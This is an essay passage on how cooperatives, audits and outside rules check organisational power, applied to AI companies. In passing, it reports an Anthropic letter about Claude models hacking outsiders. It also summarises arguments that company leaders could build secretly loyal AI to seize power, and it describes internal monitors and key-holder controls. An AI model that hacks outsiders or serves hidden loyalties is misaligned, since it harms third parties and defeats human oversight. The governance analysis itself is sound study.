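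A much larger trial did not reproduce most of these benefits. Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, followed 187 Ugandan health centres and 7,288 households, and modelled their programme closely on the first one. Residents received report cards comparing their centre with the district average. Trained facilitators helped residents and staff write separate plans and then a joint agreement, and returned every six months to check progress.

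After 20 months, residents were not monitoring staff more closely or putting more pressure on them. They used the centres no more often than before, and child deaths did not fall. The quality of care and patients' satisfaction improved slightly, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely results vary). Centres in the programme were also 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important medicines. This may have been partly because staff stole fewer of them, since 88% of households thought health workers' private sale of drugs was an important cause of poor care. Staff may also have ordered supplies more promptly.

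Raffler and colleagues attribute these improvements to the programme's direct effect on staff rather than to pressure from residents. The effect on quality was almost twice as large where local government officials attended the programme's meetings. This may be because officials could discipline staff, which residents had hardly any means of doing. But the officials chose whether to attend, so something else about those places may explain the difference.

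Child mortality in Uganda had also fallen, from 117 deaths before the age of five per 1,000 children in 2004, when the first trial began, to 59 in 2014. Similar trials in other countries suggest that programmes like this have the largest effects where health is worst.

| Place and starting year | Child deaths per 1,000 births at the start | More pressure on staff | More use of clinics | Better care | Fewer child deaths |
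|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | No | No | Not reported |
| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | No | No | Not reported |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Uttar Pradesh, India, 2016 | 78 | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | No |
| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the first Ugandan trial found that residents put more pressure on staff. In Sierra Leone, residents put no more pressure on staff but fewer children died, possibly because more children were treated at clinics. A programme that saves lives is therefore not necessarily evidence that ordinary people are good at supervising those in charge.

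Information still seems necessary. J-PAL's *the power of information in community monitoring* (2015) reports that Ugandan communities without data on their clinic's performance could not identify and challenge poor behaviour. They focused on problems that only higher authorities could fix, while communities with the data worked on absent staff, opening hours and waiting times. But villagers in the larger trial also had such data, and they could not tell whether poor results came from the staff or from a shortage of money and supplies. Members of a cooperative face the same difficulty when a manager blames bad results on the market.

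### Local spending and layers of government

Studies of whole countries disagree about whether dividing power reduces corruption. Fisman and Gatti, in *Decentralization and Corruption*, compared 57 countries, using averages for 1980 to 1995. Countries where state and local governments did more of the public spending were rated less corrupt, after adjusting for income, population and civil liberties. Where these governments' share of spending was 14 percentage points higher, the corruption score was about 0.09 lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

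Corruption may influence how much power a government shares, since corrupt national officials have a reason to keep control of money. Fisman and Gatti tried to allow for this by using the origin of each country's legal system to predict how decentralised it would be, and the estimated benefit of decentralisation became larger. But this method works only if legal tradition affects corruption mainly through decentralisation, and they acknowledge that it might also affect corruption through property rights.

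Fan, Lin and Treisman (2008), in *Political decentralization and corruption*, used a survey of managers at more than 9,000 firms in 80 countries. Managers reported more frequent bribery in countries with more tiers of government and, for a given level of local revenue, in countries where local governments had more employees.

An example shows why extra tiers might cause more bribery. Suppose 100 firms want a permit, and each extra dollar in total bribes makes one firm give up. A single corrupt official who wants as much money as possible will charge each firm $50. If *n* officials each control part of the permit and set their bribes separately, each ignores the bribes the others lose when a higher demand drives firms away. The total bribe per firm rises to 100*n*/(*n* + 1) dollars.

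| Officials who each demand a bribe | Total bribe per firm ($) | Firms that still apply | Money collected ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 75 | 25 | 1,875 |
| 6 | 86 | 14 | 1,224 |

With six officials, each firm pays more but the officials collect less in total. In the mid-1990s Singapore had one tier of government and Uganda had six, though some tiers may not be able to demand bribes.

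The two studies may both be right, because they measure different things. A country can let its towns spend much of the public money without having many tiers of government. Fan and colleagues also found less frequent bribery where local governments received more revenue relative to the size of the economy, but they found the same for central governments. The studies also measure corruption differently. Fisman and Gatti used ratings of how corrupt each country seemed, which can be misleading. Experts considered Argentina and Macedonia about equally corrupt in 2000, but in surveys from the late 1990s Argentines were three and a half times as likely to report that an official had expected a bribe.

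### What this means for companies

The village experiments changed who monitored the officials but gave no one a new vote or ownership share. They provide good evidence on audits and meetings but little on what would happen if a company's staff or users elected its board. Members who can dismiss a director have a power that residents in Uganda lacked, and Olken's results on re-election suggest that this power matters.

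Missing gravel is also easier to measure than most abuses at an AI company. An auditor can check whether an executive bought computing power from a relative's firm, but honest experts may disagree about whether a model was safe to release. Outside audits are therefore likely to work better against theft than against bad judgement.

Comparisons between countries are even weaker evidence, because countries with different systems also differ in wealth, law and history. But the example of the permit officials suggests a way to distinguish between kinds of shared control. A thousand members who vote together make one decision, and no single member can sell it. If five bodies each have a veto, a supplier may have to satisfy all five, and each can ask for something in return for its approval. Vetoes over a few matters, such as a sale of the company, create fewer opportunities for this than vetoes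 over everyday contracts.

### The Co-operative Bank

The Co-operative Group, a British consumer cooperative with millions of members, owned food shops, funeral homes and the Co-operative Bank. In June 2013 the bank disclosed that it was £1.5 billion short of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses on loans. By the end of the year, bondholders, including American hedge funds, had taken 70% of the bank in a rescue, leaving the group with 30%.

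Sir Christopher Kelly investigated the shortfall in *Failings in Management and Governance* (2014). He blamed much of it on the bank's 2009 merger with Britannia Building Society, which had made risky loans on commercial property. The bank had also managed its capital badly, spent heavily on a computer system it abandoned, and had to compensate customers it had wrongly sold insurance to. Kelly criticised the executives, the bank's board for failing to supervise them, and the group's board for failing as the bank's owner.

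The bank's chairman from 2010 to 2013 was Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister and former local councillor with little banking experience. He told a parliamentary committee that the bank had assets of £3 billion, when the true figure was about £47 billion.

Lord Myners, a former government minister and company chairman, examined the whole group in his *Report of the Independent Governance Review* (2014). Nearly all of the board's roughly 20 directors had risen through elected regional boards or represented other cooperatives. He concluded that most lacked the experience to oversee such a large and complicated business. Ordinary members had little direct influence, because representatives cast the votes that mattered. Myners proposed a smaller board with experienced independent directors, and a separate council to represent members. Later in 2014, the group adopted a board with a majority of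 independent directors and three directors nominated by members. It also adopted a members' council and direct voting for members.

The bank is mainly an example of incompetence, which elections do not prevent if voters cannot judge candidates' skills. Financial experience is not enough either, since several British banks with professional boards and ordinary shareholders had collapsed in 2008. The bank's outside auditor, KPMG, did not prevent the failure, and in 2019 Britain's accounting regulator fined the firm £4 million over its audit of the bank's 2009 accounts.

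### Pedernales Electric Cooperative

Corruption was more clearly to blame at Pedernales Electric Cooperative in Texas, the largest electric cooperative in the United States. Bennie Fuelberg ran it for about three decades until 2008. The board controlled nominations, and members had no real choice of candidates. Fuelberg had the cooperative's law firm secretly pass money to his brother and a director's son.

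Members sued in 2007, and journalists reported on directors' pay and travel. In 2008 the cooperative opened its board elections to candidates nominated by members. Juries later convicted both Fuelberg and Walter Demond, the lawyer who helped him, of misusing the cooperative's money.

Equal votes had not protected the members, because the board decided whom they could vote for. Membership did help a few members, who volunteered to act for the rest, take the cooperative to court, but only after the abuse had continued for years.

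Both cases are famous because something went wrong. Nobody commissions an inquiry into a cooperative because its managers have been honest for 40 years. If inquiries follow only scandals, their reports will look equally alarming whether 1% or 20% of cooperatives are corrupt. The two cases show how shared control can fail, but not that cooperatives fail more often than investor-owned companies.

### Outside checks on AI companies

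AI companies have a strong incentive to describe their failures generously. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin cites a letter in which Anthropic told Congress about incidents where its Claude models had hacked outsiders. The company blamed a "misconfiguration" and said the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals, but later backed away from the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled this better.

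In September 2026 Amodei proposed "embedded evaluators", outsiders who would have access similar to an employee's, check safety practices and report incidents. That month Anthropic announced an eight-week agreement with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, METR would have access to Anthropic's staff and internal transcripts. Anthropic and METR chose each other, and donors pay for METR's work.

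An evaluator such as METR could be especially useful if it reported to Anthropic's trustees, who can replace most of the directors, as well as to management. Olken found that audits worked best before an election, which suggests that information is most useful when it reaches people who can dismiss those responsible.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It is voluntary and has no legal force, so unless the government adds rules, each company will presumably choose and pay its own auditor. A board normally appoints its own committees. At Meta, which signed the accord, Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect the whole board, so the committee's members would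 owe their seats to him.

A company that chooses its auditor can look for a lenient one. Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe practice. If the company privately consults five and publishes only the most favourable result, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Requiring companies to publish every audit they commission would prevent this.

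Illinois has passed a law requiring audits rather than relying on voluntary promises, but a legal duty does not by itself make the auditor independent. If the company hires and pays the auditor, as companies usually do for their financial accounts, an auditor who wants the work again next year has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a fee charged to all AI developers. Olken's villages had no say in choosing their auditors, who worked for the national government.

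### Whether METR is independent

METR avoids direct payment by the companies it evaluates, but critics say its funding is still a conflict of interest. In September 2026 Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, argued that METR ultimately depends on money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an investor in Anthropic. Bass claims that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund the Good Ventures Foundation and Coefficient Giving, two philanthropic organisations that support METR. If so, favourable evaluations could raise the value of shares that help to fund METR. Bass called for a congressional investigation. Protos reported his allegations without verifying them.

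Forbes estimated that the stake Moskovitz and his wife gave to a nonprofit was at most 0.8% of Anthropic. At the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that stake could have been worth more than $7 billion. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving.

METR says it has never received payment for an assessment that identifies a company, and that it seeks a broad range of independent funders. It refuses money from AI companies, though they give it substantial free use of their models for testing. Moskovitz says his foundation holds all of his Anthropic shares and that he gains nothing personally from them. Coefficient Giving's chief executive says the shares did not go to his organisation.

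These replies answer the suggestion that Anthropic pays for good reviews or that Moskovitz profits from them. They do not fully answer the concern about donors, since a foundation can want its investments to grow even if no individual profits. But any such influence would have to pass through several organisations, and Bass does not show that any donor changed one of METR's findings. Donors who care about AI safety may also want METR to be strict.

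METR's dependence on access may be a more immediate weakness. Anthropic can decline to renew an eight-week agreement, and an evaluator that expects this may soften its criticism even without pressure from donors. In October, according to a heading in Mowshowitz's article, METR questioned the method of a risk report but agreed that the risk was low. An evaluator might well reach that conclusion whether it was independent or just wanted its agreement renewed. A finding that forced Anthropic to delay a profitable model would be better evidence of METR's independence, especially if Anthropic then renewed the agreement.

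## Power that internal votes do not reach

An honest and well-audited organisation can still harm people who have no vote in it. Members may vote for the harm if they all gain by keeping others out. Members can also own an organisation but have little practical control over it if its managers command AI systems that do most of the work.

### The Associated Press

In the 1940s, no single American newspaper could afford to gather all the world's news, so more than 1,200 of them shared the cost through a cooperative, the Associated Press (AP). AP made no profit from its members. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Associated Press et al. v. United States* (1945) explains how the cooperative also kept out new competitors.

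AP supplied news only to its members. Each member had to give AP the news that broke in its district and could not sell that news to anyone else. A newspaper that could not join was therefore unable to buy news from AP or any of its members, which together had 83% of the circulation of English-language dailies.

AP's board could admit a newspaper free of charge if the paper did not compete with a member. If it did compete, the local member could protest, and until 1942 overruling the protest required the votes of four fifths of all members. With 1,247 members, that meant 998 votes, so the protest would stand if 250 members did not vote.

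After complaints led to a government investigation, AP lowered the threshold to a majority of those voting. But a newcomer whose competitor objected now also had to pay 10% of everything that members in the same city and market had paid AP since October 1900. A new morning newspaper in New York would have owed more than $1.4 million.

The government sued under the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and won. The justices ruled that AP could break the law without having a complete monopoly. They also ruled that its cooperative form gave it no exemption, because agreements meant to stifle competition "cannot be immunized by adopting a membership device". Congress had passed special laws for farm cooperatives and trade unions, but not for news.

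After the ruling, AP remained a cooperative and could still restrict admission. However, members could no longer set conditions for a local rival to join, and AP had to ignore the effect on competition when it considered an application. Excluded newspapers gained a fair chance to join, but they could not vote until they became members.

Smaller associations may have more freedom to choose their members. In 2022 a federal appeals court contrasted the Hollywood Foreign Press Association, a group of entertainment journalists, with the organisation in *Associated Press v. United States*, which was large, explicitly excluded competitors and forbade its members to deal with outsiders.

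AP members got an extra vote in board elections for every $25 of AP bonds they owned, and 99 members, about 8% of the total, held more than half of the bonds. But one vote per member would not have removed the motive to exclude other newspapers. Every established newspaper benefited from the power to block a local rival, and the rivals had no vote.

### Visa

Visa let any number of banks join but barred them from issuing certain rivals' cards. About 14,000 banks owned its American network, according to the Second Circuit appeals court in *U.S. v. Visa* (2003). Under a 1991 bylaw, a bank automatically lost its membership if it issued American Express or Discover cards. MasterCard, which about 20,000 banks owned, adopted a similar rule in 1996. Each network let its members issue the other's cards, and many banks belonged to both.

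Visa's members handled about 47% of credit and charge card spending in 1999, and MasterCard's handled about 26%. The networks' rules required a bank to give up both networks if it issued American Express cards, and no bank in the continental United States would do so. The rules did not apply in Puerto Rico, where Banco Popular issued American Express cards. The trial court found evidence that Banco Popular and two other banks would have issued them on the mainland without the rules.

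Visa compared its rule to a contract in which Coca-Cola forbids its truckers to carry Pepsi. American courts usually allow such contracts. The appeals court rejected the comparison because Coca-Cola is one company, whereas the banks were thousands of competitors who had agreed to limit how they competed. A cooperative of competing businesses can therefore break the law with a rule that a single company might be free to impose.

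These rulings matter for AI developers that want to own a laboratory together or agree on when to release models. The judges in Visa's case weighed the rule's harm to competition against its benefits to competition, and a gain in safety is not obviously a benefit to competition. The AP ruling also quotes an earlier decision, which held that good motives do not excuse an antitrust violation.

The merchants who accepted Visa cards had no vote in the network either. On a typical $100 sale, they received $98 and the banks kept $2. Merchants testified that they could not refuse Visa or MasterCard even if fees rose sharply, because their customers wanted to use the cards. Spreading Visa's ownership across thousands of banks did not protect merchants, because those banks collected the fees.

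Some banks probably had more influence than others. When American Express sued for damages in November 2004, it named eight banks as well as the two networks. It chose those banks partly because they had representatives on a network's board when the rules took effect, according to CU Times' *American Express Sues Visa, MasterCard and Eight Banks* (2004).

### Who would belong to an AI cooperative

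An AI cooperative could repeat either pattern. Suppose 200 hospitals jointly own a model that drafts clinical notes. They could refuse to supply a new hospital that competes with one of them, as AP's members did with newspapers, or expel any hospital that tried a rival model, as Visa threatened to do with banks. Either decision might pass easily even if each hospital had one vote.

Whether the members are workers, users or suppliers, many of the people whom the model affects would have no vote.

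| Group | Vote if the model's builders own it | Vote if hospitals own it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who build the model | Yes | No |
| Hospitals that use it | No | Yes |
| Patients whose notes it drafts | No | No |
| Typists whose jobs it replaces | No | No |
| Hospitals that cannot get access | No | No |

A charter could admit some of these groups, but defining who is affected is difficult because it depends on the decision. Releasing a model affects people who lose work to it, while delaying it affects patients who would have benefited. For a general model with more than a billion users, nearly everyone could be affected.

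A multi-stakeholder charter could give each group a fixed share of the vote, so that five million patients did not automatically outvote 200 hospitals, but the founders would have to decide how large a share each group deserves. The people a decision harms most could also be a small minority within their group.

Another option is to choose a panel of the public at random, which avoids asking millions of people to study every question. A panel of 100 would almost certainly include someone from a group that makes up 10% of the population. If the group makes up 1%, there is a 37% chance that the panel will include none of its members. Even if it includes one or two, the rest can outvote them. A panel would give small groups a hearing more reliably if it had to take evidence from the people a decision would harm most.

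Outsiders may get more protection from enforceable rights than from a tiny share of the vote. The hospitals' charter could require the cooperative to supply any hospital on equal terms and let members use competing models. A regulator or court would need the power to enforce this, because the members could otherwise repeal it. Access rights help people who want the model but cannot get it, while patients it harms and typists it replaces would instead need compensation, safety rules or public support.

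### When an organisation needs fewer people

Members' votes may also lose practical force inside the organisation. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep essential services running. Any of them can refuse. If AI systems can do their work, a small group may no longer need their consent.

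Davidson and his co-authors write mainly about the seizure of a state, but AI companies play a large part in their argument. A company's leaders could make its systems openly loyal to them, or build in a secret loyalty that users and regulators fail to detect. They could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade or attack computer networks on a scale their opponents could not match.

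They propose remedies within companies that would limit what leaders can do with AI systems, whoever owns the shares. The systems should refuse to help anyone take power illegitimately, including the head of the company that built them. Independent experts should check models for hidden loyalties. Companies should monitor internal use, prevent any one person from having unrestricted access, and tell outsiders what their systems can do.

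The same argument applies to worker ownership. Workers in a cooperative have power both because they vote and because the business cannot run without them. OpenAI's staff had no vote in 2023 but reversed the board's decision by threatening to leave. If AI does a fraction *a* of the work and a fraction *s* of the staff leave, the organisation loses *s*(1 − *a*) of its work, assuming that every task matters equally and nobody replaces those who leave.

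| Work done by AI (%) | Work lost if 95% of staff leave (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95 |
| 50 | 47.5 |
| 90 | 9.5 |
| 99 | About 1 |

But some tasks matter more than others. If every new model needs approval from one of ten human reviewers, those ten can stop all releases by leaving together, even if AI does 99% of the work. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Automation may therefore give a few employees more bargaining power for a time, while most of their colleagues lose theirs.

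Automation could also reverse the way a worker cooperative spreads control, because the cooperative would no longer need new members. Suppose it has 1,000 members, 5% of the remaining members retire each year, and AI takes over their work. Without expelling anyone or hiring non-voting workers, it will shrink to about 600 members after ten years and 215 after thirty. It may still be producing far more than before.

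According to The Decoder, in one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In a worker cooperative with 100 members, 51 people could make decisions that would once have needed at least 5,001 votes. The members might govern themselves democratically, but very few people could still control a large part of the economy.

### How much AI research AI already does

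The most detailed figures on this come from Anthropic, which estimated that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that AI does at least large parts of more than 90% of that work. Anthropic found no area of its research where Claude had reached AL5.

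The 26% is a share of work, not of jobs, so it does not mean that Anthropic could dismiss a quarter of its researchers. Anthropic also made the estimate itself, by examining Slack messages and other internal documents. But the increase within six months is large enough to make staff leverage a practical question for anyone designing a worker-owned AI company now.

In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it was taken and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed completed work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a person. Whoever decides what the monitors look for therefore has a good deal of power over what people at the company find out.

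METR, the nonprofit evaluator, published a more independent assessment on 5 November 2026, based on internal data and staff interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research but was very uncertain about that share.

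METR also found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, not replacements, which suggests that Anthropic's staff still have considerable leverage. But it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions could soon matter more. Some employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which is hard to reconcile with a doubling overall unless other steps, such as review or waiting for computing power, slow the work.

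Outsiders cannot check much of this. Before the report was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the seven founders who control the company's special voting share, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing the details could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the evidence lets the company's leaders decide how much the public learns about their dependence on staff. Members of a cooperative could give themselves the right to see the full report in confidence.

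### What owners can still do

Legal ownership still determines who may dismiss the managers. If members elect a new board and it replaces the chief executive, the former chief executive has no right to keep using the organisation's computers, money or models, and courts can enforce this. Davidson and his co-authors describe how leaders might use very capable AI to escape such limits, but merely running an efficient company with few staff does not free a manager from them.

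Automation could strengthen or weaken a board, depending largely on who can grant and withdraw access to the AI systems. If AI had done most of OpenAI's work in 2023 and the board had controlled the systems, the staff's threat to leave would have been weaker. If Sam Altman had controlled them, the board might have been even weaker than it was.

A cooperative can make practical control follow its members' votes. Its charter could let the board cancel a dismissed manager's access immediately, and require several key holders to approve any change to the most powerful models or their monitors. Suppose each key holder has a 10% chance of going along with an abuse. If two of three must agree, the chance that the abuse is approved falls from 10% to 2.8%, assuming they decide independently. Three close colleagues appointed by the chief executive might offer little more protection than one, so members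 should elect some of the key holders.

Members who are users, or who represent the public, have votes that don't depend on working for the cooperative. Archives and historians would remain members of READ-COOP even if it automated every job. A cooperative that expects to need few workers could give users or the public a share of the vote from the beginning, before a shrinking group of worker-members has a reason to refuse. Users can also put pressure on managers by taking their money elsewhere, unless they have as little choice as the merchants who accepted Visa.

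### Courts, regulators and competitors

Competitors, courts and governments can limit what any owner does, however the organisation divides its votes. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) make a broad case for such outside limits. They propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth centre of power alongside people, the state and enterprises, with checks and balances among all four. They argue that when systems influence what people know and which benefits or loans they receive, the effects reach far beyond the company that owns them. They do not claim that these systems are conscious or should have the rights of a person.

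This supports the case for public rules, although governments can apply them without accepting that AI is an actor in its own right. Treating AI as an actor could let executives blame a system for their own decisions. The proposal relies on a state that divides power among its institutions, so it offers less protection where one party or leader controls the courts.

Outside limits can also take a long time to work. An Illinois court struck down AP members' absolute veto over local rivals, and AP reorganised in New York in 1900 with a right of protest instead. The Supreme Court ended members' power over their rivals' applications only 45 years later. A trial judge ruled against Visa's 1991 rule in 2001, but the rule stayed in force during the appeal, according to American Banker's *Visa You Can't Leave Us Even If You Don't Love Us*. The case ended only on 4 October 2004, when the Supreme Court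 declined to hear it (*Visa U. S. A., Inc. v. United States*, 2004).

An AI developer could release many generations of models in 13 years. Rules that apply before a release would work faster than lawsuits, but regulators would have to judge dangers that nobody has yet seen in use. Competition can work faster still if customers can switch to another developer, but it gives less protection to people who are not customers and may push every developer to release models sooner.
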